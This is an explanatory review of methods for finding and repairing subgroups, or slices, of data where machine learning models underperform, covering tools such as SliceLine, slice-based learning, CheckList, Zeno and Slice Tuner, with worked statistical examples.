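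Slice Finder therefore uses alpha-investing, a method from Foster and Stine's *Alpha-Investing* (2008) designed for tests that arrive one after another. The method limits the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of all discoveries. The tester starts with a budget of error probability and stakes an amount a of it on each test. In the version that Zhao and colleagues describe, the starting budget is usually 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. A slice passes if its p-value is at most a. The budget grows by up to 0.05 if the slice passes and shrinks by a/(1 − a) if it fails. Testing stops when the budget reaches zero.

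Suppose the tester wants the starting budget to last for ten failures. Each stake is then about 0.0047, and each failure uses up a tenth of the starting budget, while one discovery can add enough for ten more failures. A search can therefore continue for a long time if it keeps finding real problems, but it stops after ten failures if it finds none.

Slice Finder takes more risk by staking its whole budget on every test. A single failure leaves nothing for later tests, so the tool starts with large slices, which are the most likely to pass. On the census data, this approach was slightly more accurate than Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg.

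The protection is weaker than it looks because Slice Finder screens slices by effect size before it tests them. Alpha-investing requires that a harmless slice pass the test with a probability no higher than the stake, whatever the earlier results. But if losses vary equally inside and outside a slice of 25 people, an effect size of 0.4 gives a t-statistic of about 2, which is significant at the 5% level, so any harmless slice of this size that passes the screen by chance will also pass the test at that level. Large slices are much safer because a harmless slice of 1,000 people almost never reaches an effect size of 0.4 by chance.

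### SliceLine's score

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, replaced the tests with a score that weighs a slice's error against its size. Unlike Slice Finder, SliceLine compares the slice with the whole dataset:

score = w × (mean error in S / mean error overall − 1) − (1 − w) × (n/|S| − 1)

Here n is the number of examples in the dataset and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The first term rewards high error and the second penalises small size. The whole dataset always scores 0, and SliceLine returns the highest-scoring slices above 0. It also requires a minimum support, by default 1% of the data or 32 examples, whichever is larger.

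If a slice contains 100 of 1,000 cases and its average error is four times the overall average, the first bracket is 4 − 1 = 3 and the second is 10 − 1 = 9. At a weight of 0.95, the score is 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 9 = 2.40. At a weight of 0.5, it is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 9 = −3.0, so SliceLine would not report the slice.

| Slice of 1,000 cases | Share of all errors | Score at 0.95 | Score at 0.6 | Score at 0.5 |
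|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cases, 8 times the average error | 32% | 5.45 | −5.4 | −8.5 |
| 100 cases, 4 times the average error | 40% | 2.40 | −1.8 | −3.0 |
| 500 cases, 1.5 times the average error | 75% | 0.43 | −0.1 | −0.25 |

Every score in the last column is negative, and no data could give a score above 0 at a weight of 0.5. At that weight, the score simplifies to ½ × (mean error in S / mean error overall − n/|S|). The ratio of mean errors equals n/|S| multiplied by the slice's share of all errors, which can't exceed 100%, so the difference can't exceed 0. Sagadeeva and Boehm call 0.5 the balanced setting and make it their algorithm's default, but most of their experiments use 0.95. The Python package Sliceline defaults to 0.6, and at that weight a slice with 10% of the data must contain more than 70% of the errors to score above 0.

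*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* had already rejected weighted scores of this kind, because users cannot easily tell how much size should matter relative to loss. The census example supports that objection. People with doctorates have 1.6 times the average loss, but only one person in 75 has a doctorate, so the group scores about −3.1 even at a weight of 0.95. Men score about 0.14, although their loss is much closer to the average.

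### How bounds make the search exact

SliceLine is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring slices without computing every score. Adding a condition to a slice can only remove examples, so its size and total error can't grow, but its average error can. A slice with an unremarkable score may therefore contain a much higher-scoring one, so SliceLine calculates an upper bound on the scores of the smaller slices inside it.

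Suppose a slice holds 100 of 1,000 cases and 10 of the 50 errors. The highest-scoring slice it could contain would have all 10 errors in 32 cases, the minimum size, and would score about 3.5 at a weight of 0.95. If the user wants only the top slice and the search has already found the 40-case slice with a score of 5.45, it can skip everything inside the slice of 100. A slice with several conditions lies inside several larger ones, and SliceLine uses the lowest of the score limits they set. The idea comes from frequent itemset mining, a family of methods for finding items that often occur together. *VISLIX* (2025) also lists these methods as the basis of another slice-finding tool, DivExplorer.

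The method works with any error that is never negative. For regression, it can use the squared error, (y − ŷ)², where y is the true value and ŷ the prediction, so nobody has to decide which predictions count as wrong. Signed errors would not work, because removing examples with negative errors could raise the total error.

SliceLine runs the search as matrix multiplication, which computers do efficiently. It represents each example as a row of zeros and ones, with one column for every possible feature value, and represents each slice the same way. Multiplying the two gives the number of the slice's conditions that the example meets. The example belongs to the slice if it meets all of them.

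Sagadeeva and Boehm tested datasets of 397 to 192 million rows. On a census table of 32,561 people and 14 columns, searching combinations of up to three conditions took 5.6 seconds on a server with 112 virtual cores. No search of this table took longer than 68 seconds, even with no limit on the number of conditions. The largest dataset, of clicks on online advertisements, had 39 columns and about 76 million distinct feature values. A cluster of 12 worker machines searched it for combinations of up to six conditions in 42 minutes.

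These speeds depend heavily on the minimum support. Only 209 of the 76 million feature values in the advertising data were common enough to qualify. With a minimum of 1%, the search would miss a failing slice of a million rows. When columns carry similar information, adding conditions hardly shrinks the slices, so Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four conditions for three of the datasets. Those results are exact only up to that depth. They suggest using the slices to collect more data or add rules, but they tested only the search, not whether these repairs help.

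*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) applies the same search to images. It describes each image in a table, with columns such as a person's gender and how much of the person is hidden, and then runs SliceLine on the table.

### AutoSlicer's distributed search

*AutoSlicer*, from researchers at Google and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, brought back statistical tests and split the work across many machines. The system first runs the model on every example. It then copies each prediction and correct answer once for every candidate slice containing the example, and labels each copy with its slice. Other machines collect the copies with the same label and compute that slice's score. Empty slices produce no copies, so they add no work at this stage. Because all of a slice's predictions are collected together, AutoSlicer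 can also compute measures that are not simple averages over examples, such as precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct.

To estimate uncertainty, AutoSlicer repeats the calculation on 20 random resamples of the data. Each example appears in a resample zero or more times, once on average. AutoSlicer uses the variation between resamples to calculate a p-value for the difference between the slice and the whole dataset. It reports slices with p below 0.01 and doesn't search for smaller slices within them.

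To save time, AutoSlicer first tests every slice with one condition, then adds conditions to the non-significant slices with the lowest p-values, on the assumption that these are the most likely to contain a failing slice. On 3,918 census records, it found 90% of the significant slices within its first 12,000 candidates, or 19% of the 63,861 in the full search up to three conditions. Searching in random order or by number of conditions took about 25,000 candidates to find the same share. On an electricity dataset, AutoSlicer needed 14,000 of 30,000 candidates (47%), compared with about 20,000 for the other orders. On two larger datasets, the full search did not finish within eight hours, so the share of significant slices it found is unknown.

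These percentages measure how quickly the search finds slices that pass the test, not whether those slices are real failures. The census search had 16 times as many candidate slices as people, and *AutoSlicer* describes no correction for the number of tests. If the model were equally accurate on every slice and the tests were well calibrated, about 640 of the 63,861 candidates would still pass at the 1% level, roughly half of them because the model seemed worse there. The full search reported 303 slices with worse performance, after removing any that lay inside another reported slice. That count alone is therefore weak evidence that the model had hundreds of separate problems. A run that tested less than half as many candidates reported 374, which the paper attributes to randomness in the resampling.

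The default minimum support of one example worsens the problem because it allows a slice to consist of a single wrong prediction. Every resample that includes that example gives the slice an accuracy of zero, so the resampling detects no uncertainty in the slice's score. Raising the minimum to 50 on the electricity data would have excluded the smallest slices and cut the number of candidates by 58%.

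### Whether the search needs formal tests

Sagadeeva and Boehm acknowledge that Slice Finder's results are statistically robust, but they object that it doesn't search inside a slice it has already reported, because this can hide the worst failures. In the table of loan applicants, the error rate is 33% for men and 50% for men aged 30 to 50. If Slice Finder reported men, it would never report men aged 30 to 50. They also argue that false discoveries are unlikely when a tool returns only a few slices, requires a large minimum support and has a person inspect the results, with statistical tests as an aid.

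Their argument is convincing for large datasets. Suppose a model has a 5% error rate and SliceLine uses a weight of 0.95. A slice with 10% of the data scores above 0 if its error rate is higher than about 7.4%. In a dataset of 100,000 cases, a slice of that size with a true error rate of 5% would need about 237 more errors than the expected 500 to score above 0, an excess of about 11 standard deviations. Chance would not produce that even in a search of millions of slices.

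With 1,000 cases, the same slice has 100 cases and needs only eight errors to get a positive score, where five are expected. Chance produces at least eight errors 13% of the time, so a search through hundreds of harmless slices would give dozens of them a positive score. The slice with four times the average error is still convincing, since 20 errors in 100 cases would occur by chance about once in ten million times. Slices with modest scores are doubtful, and a list of the top results from a small dataset can easily include them.

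Having a person inspect the slices is a weaker safeguard than requiring a large minimum support. A reader can reject a slice whose description makes no sense, but a random group such as "divorced men in sales" sounds just as plausible as a real failure. SliceLine also found groups with high error on samples from two public benchmarks, but an audit of those benchmarks by Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, confirmed no error patterns. Testing only the few slices on the final list would not solve the problem unless the test accounted for all the candidates the search had compared.

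## Slicing functions written by engineers, 2019 to 2023

Slice Finder, SliceLine and AutoSlicer search the columns of a table. Photographs and sentences don't come with columns such as "night" or "double negative", so someone has to create those columns before these methods can search them. Between 2019 and 2023, several groups built tools that let engineers define slices directly in code.

Engineers also often know which cases matter before they have seen any errors. *Overton* (Ré, Niu and colleagues, 2019) describes how Apple builds and monitors products that answer questions. Products commonly have hundreds of important subsets. One of the paper's examples is a feature that appears in an advertisement, which may account for only 0.1% of queries, but failures there matter far more than that share suggests. SliceLine's default minimum of 1% of the data would exclude such a slice.

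### Two functions for a self-driving car

In the example of cyclists at night from Chen and colleagues, the developer's two functions could be as short as these:

```
def is_night(image):                      # pixels run from 0 (black) to 255 (white)
    return image.mean() < 60

def has_bicycle(image):
    return "bicycle" in detector(image)   # detector lists the objects it finds
```

The slice contains the images for which both return true. The cut-off of 60 is a guess, which the developer would adjust after looking at images above and below it.

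Short functions like these make mistakes. To find sentences with the conjunction "or", Chen and colleagues use a function that checks `"or" in sentence`, which is also true of any sentence containing "for" or "work". That error only adds sentences without the conjunction to the slice. The bicycle function's error is more harmful because the detector is likely to miss bicycles in the dark, and the car's own model may miss the same ones. Suppose 100 night-time images show a cyclist. The detector finds the bicycle in 60 of them, and the car's model misses the cyclist in 6 of those. In the other 40, the model misses 20. The slice contains only the first 60 images, so its error rate is 10%, while the rate across all 100 is 26%.

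### How slice-based learning uses noisy functions

Chen and colleagues wanted a single model that improves on the chosen slices without getting worse elsewhere. Their method, slice-based learning, adds a few small layers to an ordinary neural network for each slice:

1. The original network, called the backbone, turns an input x into an embedding z.
2. For each slice i, an indicator head computes a score qᵢ from z. A high score means that the input probably belongs to the slice. The head learns to reproduce the output of the slicing function λᵢ.
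3. An expert layer turns z into another list of numbers, rᵢ, adapted to the slice.
4. A prediction head turns each rᵢ into a provisional answer, pᵢ, and trains only on the examples that λᵢ selects. All the slices share this head, so anything peculiar to one slice has to go into its rᵢ.
5. Attention weights set how much each expert counts. The weighted sum of the rᵢ is a new embedding, z′.
6. A final head makes the prediction from z′.

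The indicator heads estimate slice membership from z, so the slicing functions don't need to run when the model is in use. For example, a slow detector only has to process the training images once.

The attention weights come from adding the membership score to the expert's confidence, which is the size of pᵢ regardless of its sign:

aᵢ = e^(qᵢ + |pᵢ|) / Σⱼ e^(qⱼ + |pⱼ|)

The sum includes an extra slice that contains every example, so the model can still use what it learned from the whole dataset. For a night-time image without a bicycle, the numbers might be:

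| Slice | Membership score | Confidence | Sum | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 2 | 2 | 4 | 73% |
| Bicycle | −3 | 1 | −2 | 0.2% |
| All examples | 2 | 1 | 3 | 27% |

Because confidence is added to the membership score, a confident expert can outweigh a low membership score. If the bicycle expert's confidence were 8, it would get two-thirds of the weight for this image. Chen and colleagues see this as an advantage because a good expert can make up for a poor indicator. But the bicycle expert trained only on images that the detector selected, so its confidence on other images may be misplaced.

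Training minimises the sum of three losses, where L is the log loss and y the correct answer:

loss = L(final prediction, y) + Σ L(qᵢ, λᵢ(x)) + Σ λᵢ(x) × L(pᵢ, y)

The first term trains the final prediction, the second trains the indicators, and the third trains the experts. λᵢ(x) is 0 for examples outside slice i, so they add nothing to the third term for that slice.

### Results on synthetic and real data

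Chen and colleagues first tested slice-based learning on artificial points in two classes. A straight line separates over 95% of the points correctly, but the true boundary bends in two small slices. They compared the method with two existing approaches. Hard parameter sharing gives one network a separate output head for each slice, while a mixture of experts trains a separate copy of the whole network for each slice and another network to combine them. The results are F1 scores out of 100, which combine precision with recall, the share of actual positives that the model finds.

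| Method | Overall | First slice | Second slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.56 | 52.94 | 68.75 |
| Hard parameter sharing | 96.72 | 50.00 | 75.00 |
| Mixture of experts | 98.48 | 88.24 | 87.50 |
| Slice-based learning | 97.92 | 91.18 | 81.25 |

Slice-based learning performed nearly as well as the mixture of experts while using about half as many parameters. Its average gain across the two slices was 25.4 points. Chen and colleagues give the average as 38.2, but that is the gain on the first slice alone.

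Every score for the first slice is a multiple of 1/34, and every score for the second is a multiple of 1/16. This suggests that the slices held only 34 and 16 test examples and that each score is the share classified correctly. If so, slice-based learning got 31 of 34 right in the first slice and the ordinary network got 18, which is a convincing difference. In the second slice, slice-based learning got 13 of 16 right and the ordinary network got 11, a difference too small to be convincing. Slice-based learning differed from the mixture of experts by one example in each slice.

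A second artificial dataset had four slices and tested the attention weights. The full formula scored 82.7 overall, compared with 77.1 when every expert had equal weight. It was best on three of the slices and worst on the fourth.

On real data, Chen and colleagues took the language slices from other researchers' error analyses, such as sentences that contain "where" or end in a verb. For the driving videos, they used the other objects in the scene, such as buses and benches. They trained each model five times and averaged the results:

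| Task | Ordinary network, overall | Slice-based learning, overall | Average gain per slice | Largest gain on a slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 57.8 | 58.3 | 2.5 | 19.0 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 67.0 | 69.5 | 4.6 | 10.9 |
| Is there a cyclist in the frame? | 39.4 | 40.9 | 2.3 | 15.6 |

The first row uses a correlation score, and the others use F1. The paper's abstract gives 4.6 points as an overall improvement, but in the results, 4.6 points is the average gain per slice on the second task. The overall gain on that task was 2.5 points.

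That 2.5-point gain is about three times its standard error across the five runs. The overall gains on the other two tasks are smaller than their standard errors, so they could be chance. The largest gains on individual slices are also uncertain, because each is the best of about ten slices, and the two language test sets had only 1,000 and 275 examples. On the second task, hard parameter sharing with manually tuned weights scored 69.4, almost the same as slice-based learning. The benefit there seems to come from giving the model any information about the slices, and the attention mechanism mainly removes the need to tune weights by hand.

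Slices also raised the total score on SuperGLUE, a set of difficult language tasks, by 2.7 points over earlier entries with the same architecture. An article from the Stanford AI Lab reports a gain of 4.0 points, but that gain came from combining slicing functions with programs that label and alter the training data.

### Apple's Overton and the evidence from production

Overton put slice-based learning into Apple's products. Engineers who use it write no neural network code. They attach tags such as "nutrition-related queries" to records in a data file, and the system reports accuracy, precision and recall for each tag. If an engineer also marks a tag as a slice, the system adds an expert for that slice the next time it trains the model. The engineer then works out which labels in the slice to correct and where to add more.

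Ré and colleagues report that one production system improved by more than 50 F1 points on a slice of rare, ambiguous queries, with the same training data. Chen and colleagues mention gains of up to 40 points in production and call this evidence anecdotal. Neither paper gives the number of examples in these slices or the results of a comparison model, and both groups chose which successes to mention. In their controlled experiments on real data, average gains were two to five points per slice, which is a better guide to what engineers should expect.

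Ré and colleagues also report that four products made 40% to 82% fewer errors with Overton than with the systems it replaced. Besides slicing, Overton chose network designs automatically, trained one model on several tasks at once and combined conflicting labels, so the share of the improvement due to slicing is unknown.

Evidence of this kind is normal for tools that monitor models in use. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of the field, counts 45 sources that claim success in production without any evaluation and finds that user studies are rare.

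### Writing test cases from templates

The next tools used slices mainly to test models. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, which generates examples of a given kind instead of looking for them in existing data. The user starts from a list of language capabilities, such as handling negation, names and the order of events, and writes templates like "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." The tool fills in the blanks to make hundreds of sentences and reports how often the model fails.

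CheckList has three types of test. The first uses simple sentences with known answers. The second changes the input in a way that should not affect the prediction, such as replacing one city with another in a review. The third changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to a complaint should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. The last two types need no labels because they compare the model's predictions before and after the change.

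Ribeiro and colleagues tested sentiment models sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. One test used negated sentences such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." The commercial models failed on at least 98% of these, BERT on 74% and RoBERTa on 30%. Yet BERT and RoBERTa correctly classified 91.5% and 93.9% of film reviews containing negation. A slicing function that searched the reviews for negation words would not have revealed this weakness, probably because most reviews contain other clues to the writer's opinion.

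Template sentences are invented, so a failure rate of 98% on them doesn't measure how often customers write anything similar. It therefore can't be used to estimate how much a repair would improve the product.

Ribeiro and colleagues also spent five hours with the Microsoft team, which already had its own tests for negation and emojis. The team thought of about 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many unknown bugs. It planned to fix them in the next version, but the paper came out too early to report whether the fixes worked.

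### Keeping slices as reports and tests

*Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) combines slices of existing text, altered text, deliberate attacks and outside test sets in one tool. A user can select sentences with female pronouns by writing `HasPhrase(['her', 'she'])`, or supply a scoring function and keep the top 10%. The tool stores intermediate results that are slow to compute, such as grammatical analyses, so that several functions can use them. It saves the slices as a versioned collection and produces a report with the model's score on each one.

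In a three-hour session with a member of Salesforce's sentiment team, they tested 172 slices and found 12 on which the model did significantly worse, by up to 18%. Some of these may be false alarms, since testing 172 slices at the 5% level would flag about nine even if the model did no worse on any of them. They had no access to the model's training, so they could only recommend repairs.

Robustness Gym also helped diagnose failures in commercial systems that link names in a text to Wikipedia pages. Google's score fell from 54.1% in sentences where all the names were capitalized to 38.2% where none were, and Microsoft's fell from 66.0% to 35.7%. A rule that always picks the most popular page with a matching name beat all the commercial systems by at least 1.7 points and failed on many of the same slices, such as basketball and American football. Goel and colleagues concluded that the commercial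 systems tend to return the popular answer instead of using the context.

Zeno extended this approach to images, sound and other data. The user writes a Python function that computes a property of each example, such as the loudness of a recording. Zeno charts the property, and anyone on the team can select part of the chart and save it as a slice without writing code. Zeno then reports every model version's score on each slice, marks downward trends and flags scores below a limit the user has set.

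Cabrera and colleagues tried Zeno with four people who were building or auditing models. One, a researcher who had previously looked only at overall scores, was auditing a breast cancer detector with 80% accuracy on 6,635 images that had almost no descriptive data. After writing dozens of functions to measure properties such as grey levels, the researcher found that the model did much worse on dense tissue, which radiologists also find difficult. Another participant confirmed that a model that detects which way a speaker is facing did well at up to three metres and much worse at five. The sessions lasted an hour and nobody retrained a model, so they show that Zeno helps people find failures but not that it helps fix them.

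### Failures that nobody thinks to look for

The main objection to hand-written functions is that people find only the failures they think to look for. In the Salesforce session, for example, the team was mainly worried about bias towards identity groups, but the model did no worse on any of the nine identity words they tested. The 18% drop was on certain topics, which came up only in later discussion. One of Zeno's participants, who audits search engines with members of the public, said people often found problems that no researcher had considered.

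A list of capabilities to test helps people find more bugs. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 practitioners two hours each to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help covered 3.2 capabilities on average and found 2.2 bugs that they considered worth fixing. Those who received short descriptions of the capabilities covered 7.5 and found 5.5 bugs. A third group, which also had the template tool, found only slightly more bugs, 6.2. With six people in each group these figures are rough, but they suggest that most of the benefit came from the list. However, people also write the list, so it can leave out the same things they do.

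Even a failure that someone has thought of may be hard to express in code. Yang and colleagues judged that 32 of 41 CheckList tests would be difficult to write as slicing functions, including one for sentences in which the author's opinion differs from other people's. An engineer looking for comments about Muslims might search for "muslim" or "islam", but the search would miss hostile comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey. Yang and colleagues instead have a language model decide which examples belong to the slice.

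Defenders of hand-written functions reply that these functions have a different purpose, which is to check known requirements every time the model changes. A company that Cabrera and colleagues interviewed needed its transcription service to record filler words such as "um". Google's service stopped doing so after an update, and the company had to switch to Amazon's. The company already knew what it needed, so it could have tested each new version for filler words without searching for unknown failures.

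In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) recommend that applications built on language models that another company can update without notice be tested on each slice separately, with an alarm only when a slice's score changes by more than a set margin. They compared five versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on detecting toxic text. One update lowered accuracy on GitHub discussions by 16.8 points on average, while raising it on general internet comments by 11.8. Across all the updates they studied, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong, so a test that fails whenever one answer changes would fail constantly. An overall score is too coarse, because 90% of the new errors on GitHub were in toxic discussions, which made up 42.5% of the data.

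The margin has to allow for chance. If the limit is the previous version's score, an equally good new model could fail on nearly half its slices. With a margin of two standard errors, about 2% of unchanged slices still fail, which is four or five out of 200. One engineer told Cabrera and colleagues that their test set had become so large that keeping the number of failures below five made progress very hard. A large enough collection of hand-written slices produces false alarms too, even though it avoids a search through thousands of candidates.

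### What remained in use in 2025 and 2026

Slices have lasted better as a way to test models than as a way to train them. Snorkel, the open-source toolkit from the Stanford project, still documents a classifier that uses slice-based learning, but only for yes-or-no tasks. Snorkel AI, the company that grew out of the project, has separated slices from training. According to *Using data slices*, a guide to version 25.1 of its commercial platform, users can't train a model directly on a slice, but they can use slices to choose examples for labelling and to compare a model's scores.

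The slicing functions also became simpler. In version 25.1 of Snorkel AI's platform, users could define a slice by keywords or a text pattern and then correct by hand which examples belonged to it. The guide to version 25.11 describes slices that users make by filtering the data on screen or by adding examples one at a time. The platform then tracks how a language-model system performs on each slice.

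Researchers have kept the slice as a unit of testing but replaced the hand-written rule. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents that fix software bugs, where running every test after each change is expensive. The tool searches for groups of test cases on which the agent worked in similar ways and mostly succeeded or mostly failed. After a change to the model or its instructions, the tool runs a few cases from each group and ranks the groups by how likely the agent is to have got worse on them. Checking the groups in this order found the affected ones sooner than checking them in random order. Because no engineer specified the groups in advance, someone has to work out what the cases in a failing group have in common.

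## Choosing a repair and the amount of data for each slice

Collecting more examples often helps when a model does badly on a slice, but a high error rate does not by itself show that the slice has too little data. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, used the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients to train a model that predicts deaths in hospital. White patients made up 71% of the data, yet the model did best on Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4%. An engineer therefore needs to know what the error in a slice consists of before paying for more data.

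### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag split the error in a slice into three parts. Their definitions imagine training the same type of model many times, each time on a new random sample of the data. For squared error, the parts are:

- bias, the squared distance between the models' average prediction and the best prediction anyone could make from the same inputs
- variance, the average squared distance between each model's prediction and the models' average
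- noise, the average squared distance between the actual outcomes and the best possible prediction

Bias, variance and noise add up to the expected squared error. Suppose the best possible estimate for a delivery is 10 minutes, and such deliveries take 8 or 12 minutes equally often. Three models trained on different samples predict 12, 14 and 16 minutes. Their average is 14, so the bias is 16 (4 squared), the variance is 2.7 and the noise is 4, for a total of 22.7. If more data made the predictions identical without changing their average, it would remove the 2.7 from variance. A better type of model could remove the 16 from bias.

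| Largest part | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The model is too simple for the pattern in this slice | A more flexible model |
| Variance | The slice has few examples, or very varied ones | More examples from the slice |
| Noise | The inputs do not determine the outcome | Further measurements on each case |

When predictions are simply right or wrong, the majority vote of the models replaces their average, and variance can lower the error. Suppose the best answer for some input is "yes", which is correct 90% of the time. If 60% of the models predict "yes", the expected error is 42%, and more consistent models would lower it towards 10%. If only 40% predict "yes", the expected error is 58%, and more consistency would raise it towards 90%, because most models predict "no".

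If noise differs between two groups, a model can have equal error on both only if it gets extra information or does worse than it could on one of them. One example is the blood test in the first section, where one group had more uncertain cases. Noise can also come from the labels. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) describes noise as the error that label disagreement causes for a particular input. If two annotators label the same photograph differently, clearer instructions or a third opinion can reduce this noise. Consistently wrong labels do not count as noise, because a model can learn them perfectly and score well on a test set with the same mistakes.

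Engineers can estimate variance by retraining the model on random resamples of the data. Bias and noise are harder to estimate because, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out, the best possible predictor is usually unknown. But noise is the same for every model, so it cancels out when engineers compare two models on the same slice. If a more flexible model has lower error but no lower variance, the improvement comes from lower bias.

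Chen, Johansson and Sontag applied this to the same census data as Slice Finder. The error rate was 8.5 points higher for men than for women (95% interval of about 7 points either way), even though men made up two-thirds of the data. One method estimated the noise at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women, so men's incomes seem harder to predict from these columns.

They also estimated how more data would change the gaps between men and women. The model missed 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men, a 6-point gap that they expected to shrink to about 4 points with unlimited data. It wrongly predicted high incomes for 11% of the other men and 3% of the other women, and they expected this 8-point gap to stay the same. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. They suggest that finer job categories might help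 there, but they did not test this.

### FairTree's test on a single model

Retraining a large model many times takes a lot of compute. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) describes a test that needs only one trained model and its signed errors (each prediction minus the true value). To check whether the errors change with age, the test sorts the cases by age, subtracts the mean error from each signed error, and keeps a running total. It divides this total by σ√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and n is the number of cases.

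If age makes no difference, the total stays near zero. If the model overestimates young people, the total climbs and then falls back. For 100 cases with σ = 0.5, where the 50 youngest have errors 0.25 above the average, the total peaks at 50 × 0.25 / (0.5 × 10) = 2.5. Any peak above 1.36 is significant at the 5% level, and the method splits the data at the age where the peak occurs. It then runs the same test on the squared errors to find ages where the errors become more scattered, and repeats both tests within each part.

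This avoids having to choose bin edges. Debelak added 0.35 to a census model's predictions for everyone under 25. With ages grouped into decades, the method put the break at 35 instead of 25.

Debelak calls a shift in the average error "bias" and suggests repairing it by changing the training objective. He calls a change in the scatter of the errors "variance" and suggests more or better data for that group. These quantities differ from those of Chen, Johansson and Sontag. The scatter of one model's errors includes noise, so a slice with unpredictable outcomes has scattered errors even under the best possible model, and more examples would not reduce them. Retraining on a few resamples can help distinguish noise from a shortage of data. If the predictions for the slice barely change from one model to the next, a shortage of data is unlikely to be the problem.

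In simulations with 500 cases, the test correctly identified 89% of the datasets with only a shift in the average and 83% of those with only a change in scatter. On the altered census predictions, it found both planted faults but wrongly labelled each as a mixture of bias and variance. Debelak attributes these errors to the larger sample, in which even small differences are significant. The study did not include any of the suggested repairs.

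### Apparent errors that are missing labels

All of these methods treat the test labels as correct, but labels can be wrong. *VISLIX* groups the mistakes of object detectors, models that locate objects such as cars in photographs. Three engineers used it to examine 13 slices of a car detector's mistakes. In a slice of airport scenes, one engineer noticed that some detections counted as mistakes were real cars: "The model is identifying a car, but the labeler did not." In a slice of street scenes with buses, another found trucks that annotators had labelled as cars, and saved the images so that someone could correct the labels.

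Missing labels can make a detector's measured precision much too low, because the evaluation counts any detection without a matching label as false. Suppose a detector reports 10 cars in a slice and 4 match a label, which gives a precision of 40%. If 3 of the other 6 are unlabelled cars, the true precision is 70%. More training images with the same omissions would teach the detector to ignore real cars.

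The *VISLIX* study gives no count of the wrong labels, and nobody corrected them and retrained the detector, so it is unclear how much relabelling would have helped. Checking labels takes little work, though: in the 40-case slice from the first section, someone would need to look at only 16 errors. After any correction, both the old and new models need to be scored on the corrected test labels. Otherwise, a rise from 40% to 70% that came entirely from the label corrections could be mistaken for an effect of retraining.

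### Learning curves

If the labels are sound and variance seems to be the problem, the next step is to decide how many examples to acquire for each slice. A learning curve gives the expected loss on a slice as a function of n, the number of training examples from that slice. With very few examples, a model can only guess. After that, the curve usually follows a power law, loss = b × n^(−a), until it flattens and more data no longer reduces the loss.

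Suppose a driving model's loss is 10/√n on night photographs and n^(−0.1) on fog photographs:

| Training examples in the slice | Loss on night photographs | Loss on fog photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 400 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1,600 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

Going from 100 to 400 examples lowers the loss by 0.50 at night and by 0.08 in fog. Lowering the fog loss by 0.50 would take about 670 million examples. The slice with the lower loss is sometimes the better one to spend money on. At 400 examples each, the loss is higher in fog, but another 1,200 examples would lower it by 0.07 there and by 0.25 at night.

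Chen, Johansson and Sontag add a constant to the power law to represent the bias and noise that more data cannot remove. This constant is hard to estimate from small samples, but leaving it out exaggerates the benefit of extra data. Suppose a slice's true loss is 0.5 + 5/√n, where n is the number of examples. The loss is 1.5 with 25 examples and 1.0 with 100. A power law without the constant that passes through both points predicts a loss of 0.26 with 10,000 examples, but the true loss is 0.55.

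### How Slice Tuner divides a budget

Tae and Whang (2021), in *Slice Tuner*, used learning curves to decide how much data to buy for each slice. Both had worked on Slice Finder, which located failing slices but left the repair to its users. Slice Tuner needs slices that don't overlap. For slice i, let nᵢ be the current number of examples, dᵢ the number to buy and Cᵢ the price of one example. The predicted loss after the purchase is

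Lᵢ = bᵢ × (nᵢ + dᵢ)^(−aᵢ)

Slice Tuner chooses the amounts that minimise

Σ Lᵢ + λ × Σ max(0, Lᵢ/A − 1)

while spending exactly the budget, so that Σ Cᵢdᵢ = B. The first sum lowers the loss. The second penalises any slice whose predicted loss is above A, the current average across slices, and λ sets how much this matters. A standard solver finds the best amounts quickly because the problem is convex, meaning that it has no false minimum to get stuck in. The first sum counts each slice once, whatever its share of real use, so a team that cares mainly about overall accuracy would have to add weights.

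Suppose the driving model has 100 examples for each slice, all examples cost the same, and the budget covers 300 more. Slice Tuner would spend almost all of it on night photographs. The losses on the two slices would then add up to 1.13, compared with 1.21 if each slice got 150 of the new examples.

The night loss is now 0.50 and the fog loss 0.63, so the penalty applies to fog for a second budget of 300 examples. With λ = 1, about 200 of them would go to fog, compared with about 80 without the penalty. With the penalty, the two losses would end up 0.12 apart instead of 0.19, and their total would be about 0.02 higher than without it.

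To estimate each slice's learning curve, Slice Tuner trains models on ten random subsets of different sizes, measures their loss on separate validation examples and fits a power law that gives more weight to the larger subsets. It repeats the fit to get five curves and averages them. Doing this for each slice separately would take hundreds of training runs, so Slice Tuner shrinks all the slices at once and uses each trained model for every slice's curve. With ten slices, this made the process 11 to 12 times faster and gave similar results.

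The curves also shift as data arrives, because examples from one slice affect the model's loss on the others. Tae and Whang tested this on a dataset of faces, where the model had to recognise a person's race. As they added photographs of white men and kept the other slices at 300 images, the loss rose for most other slices but fell for white women, whose photographs were the most similar to those being added.

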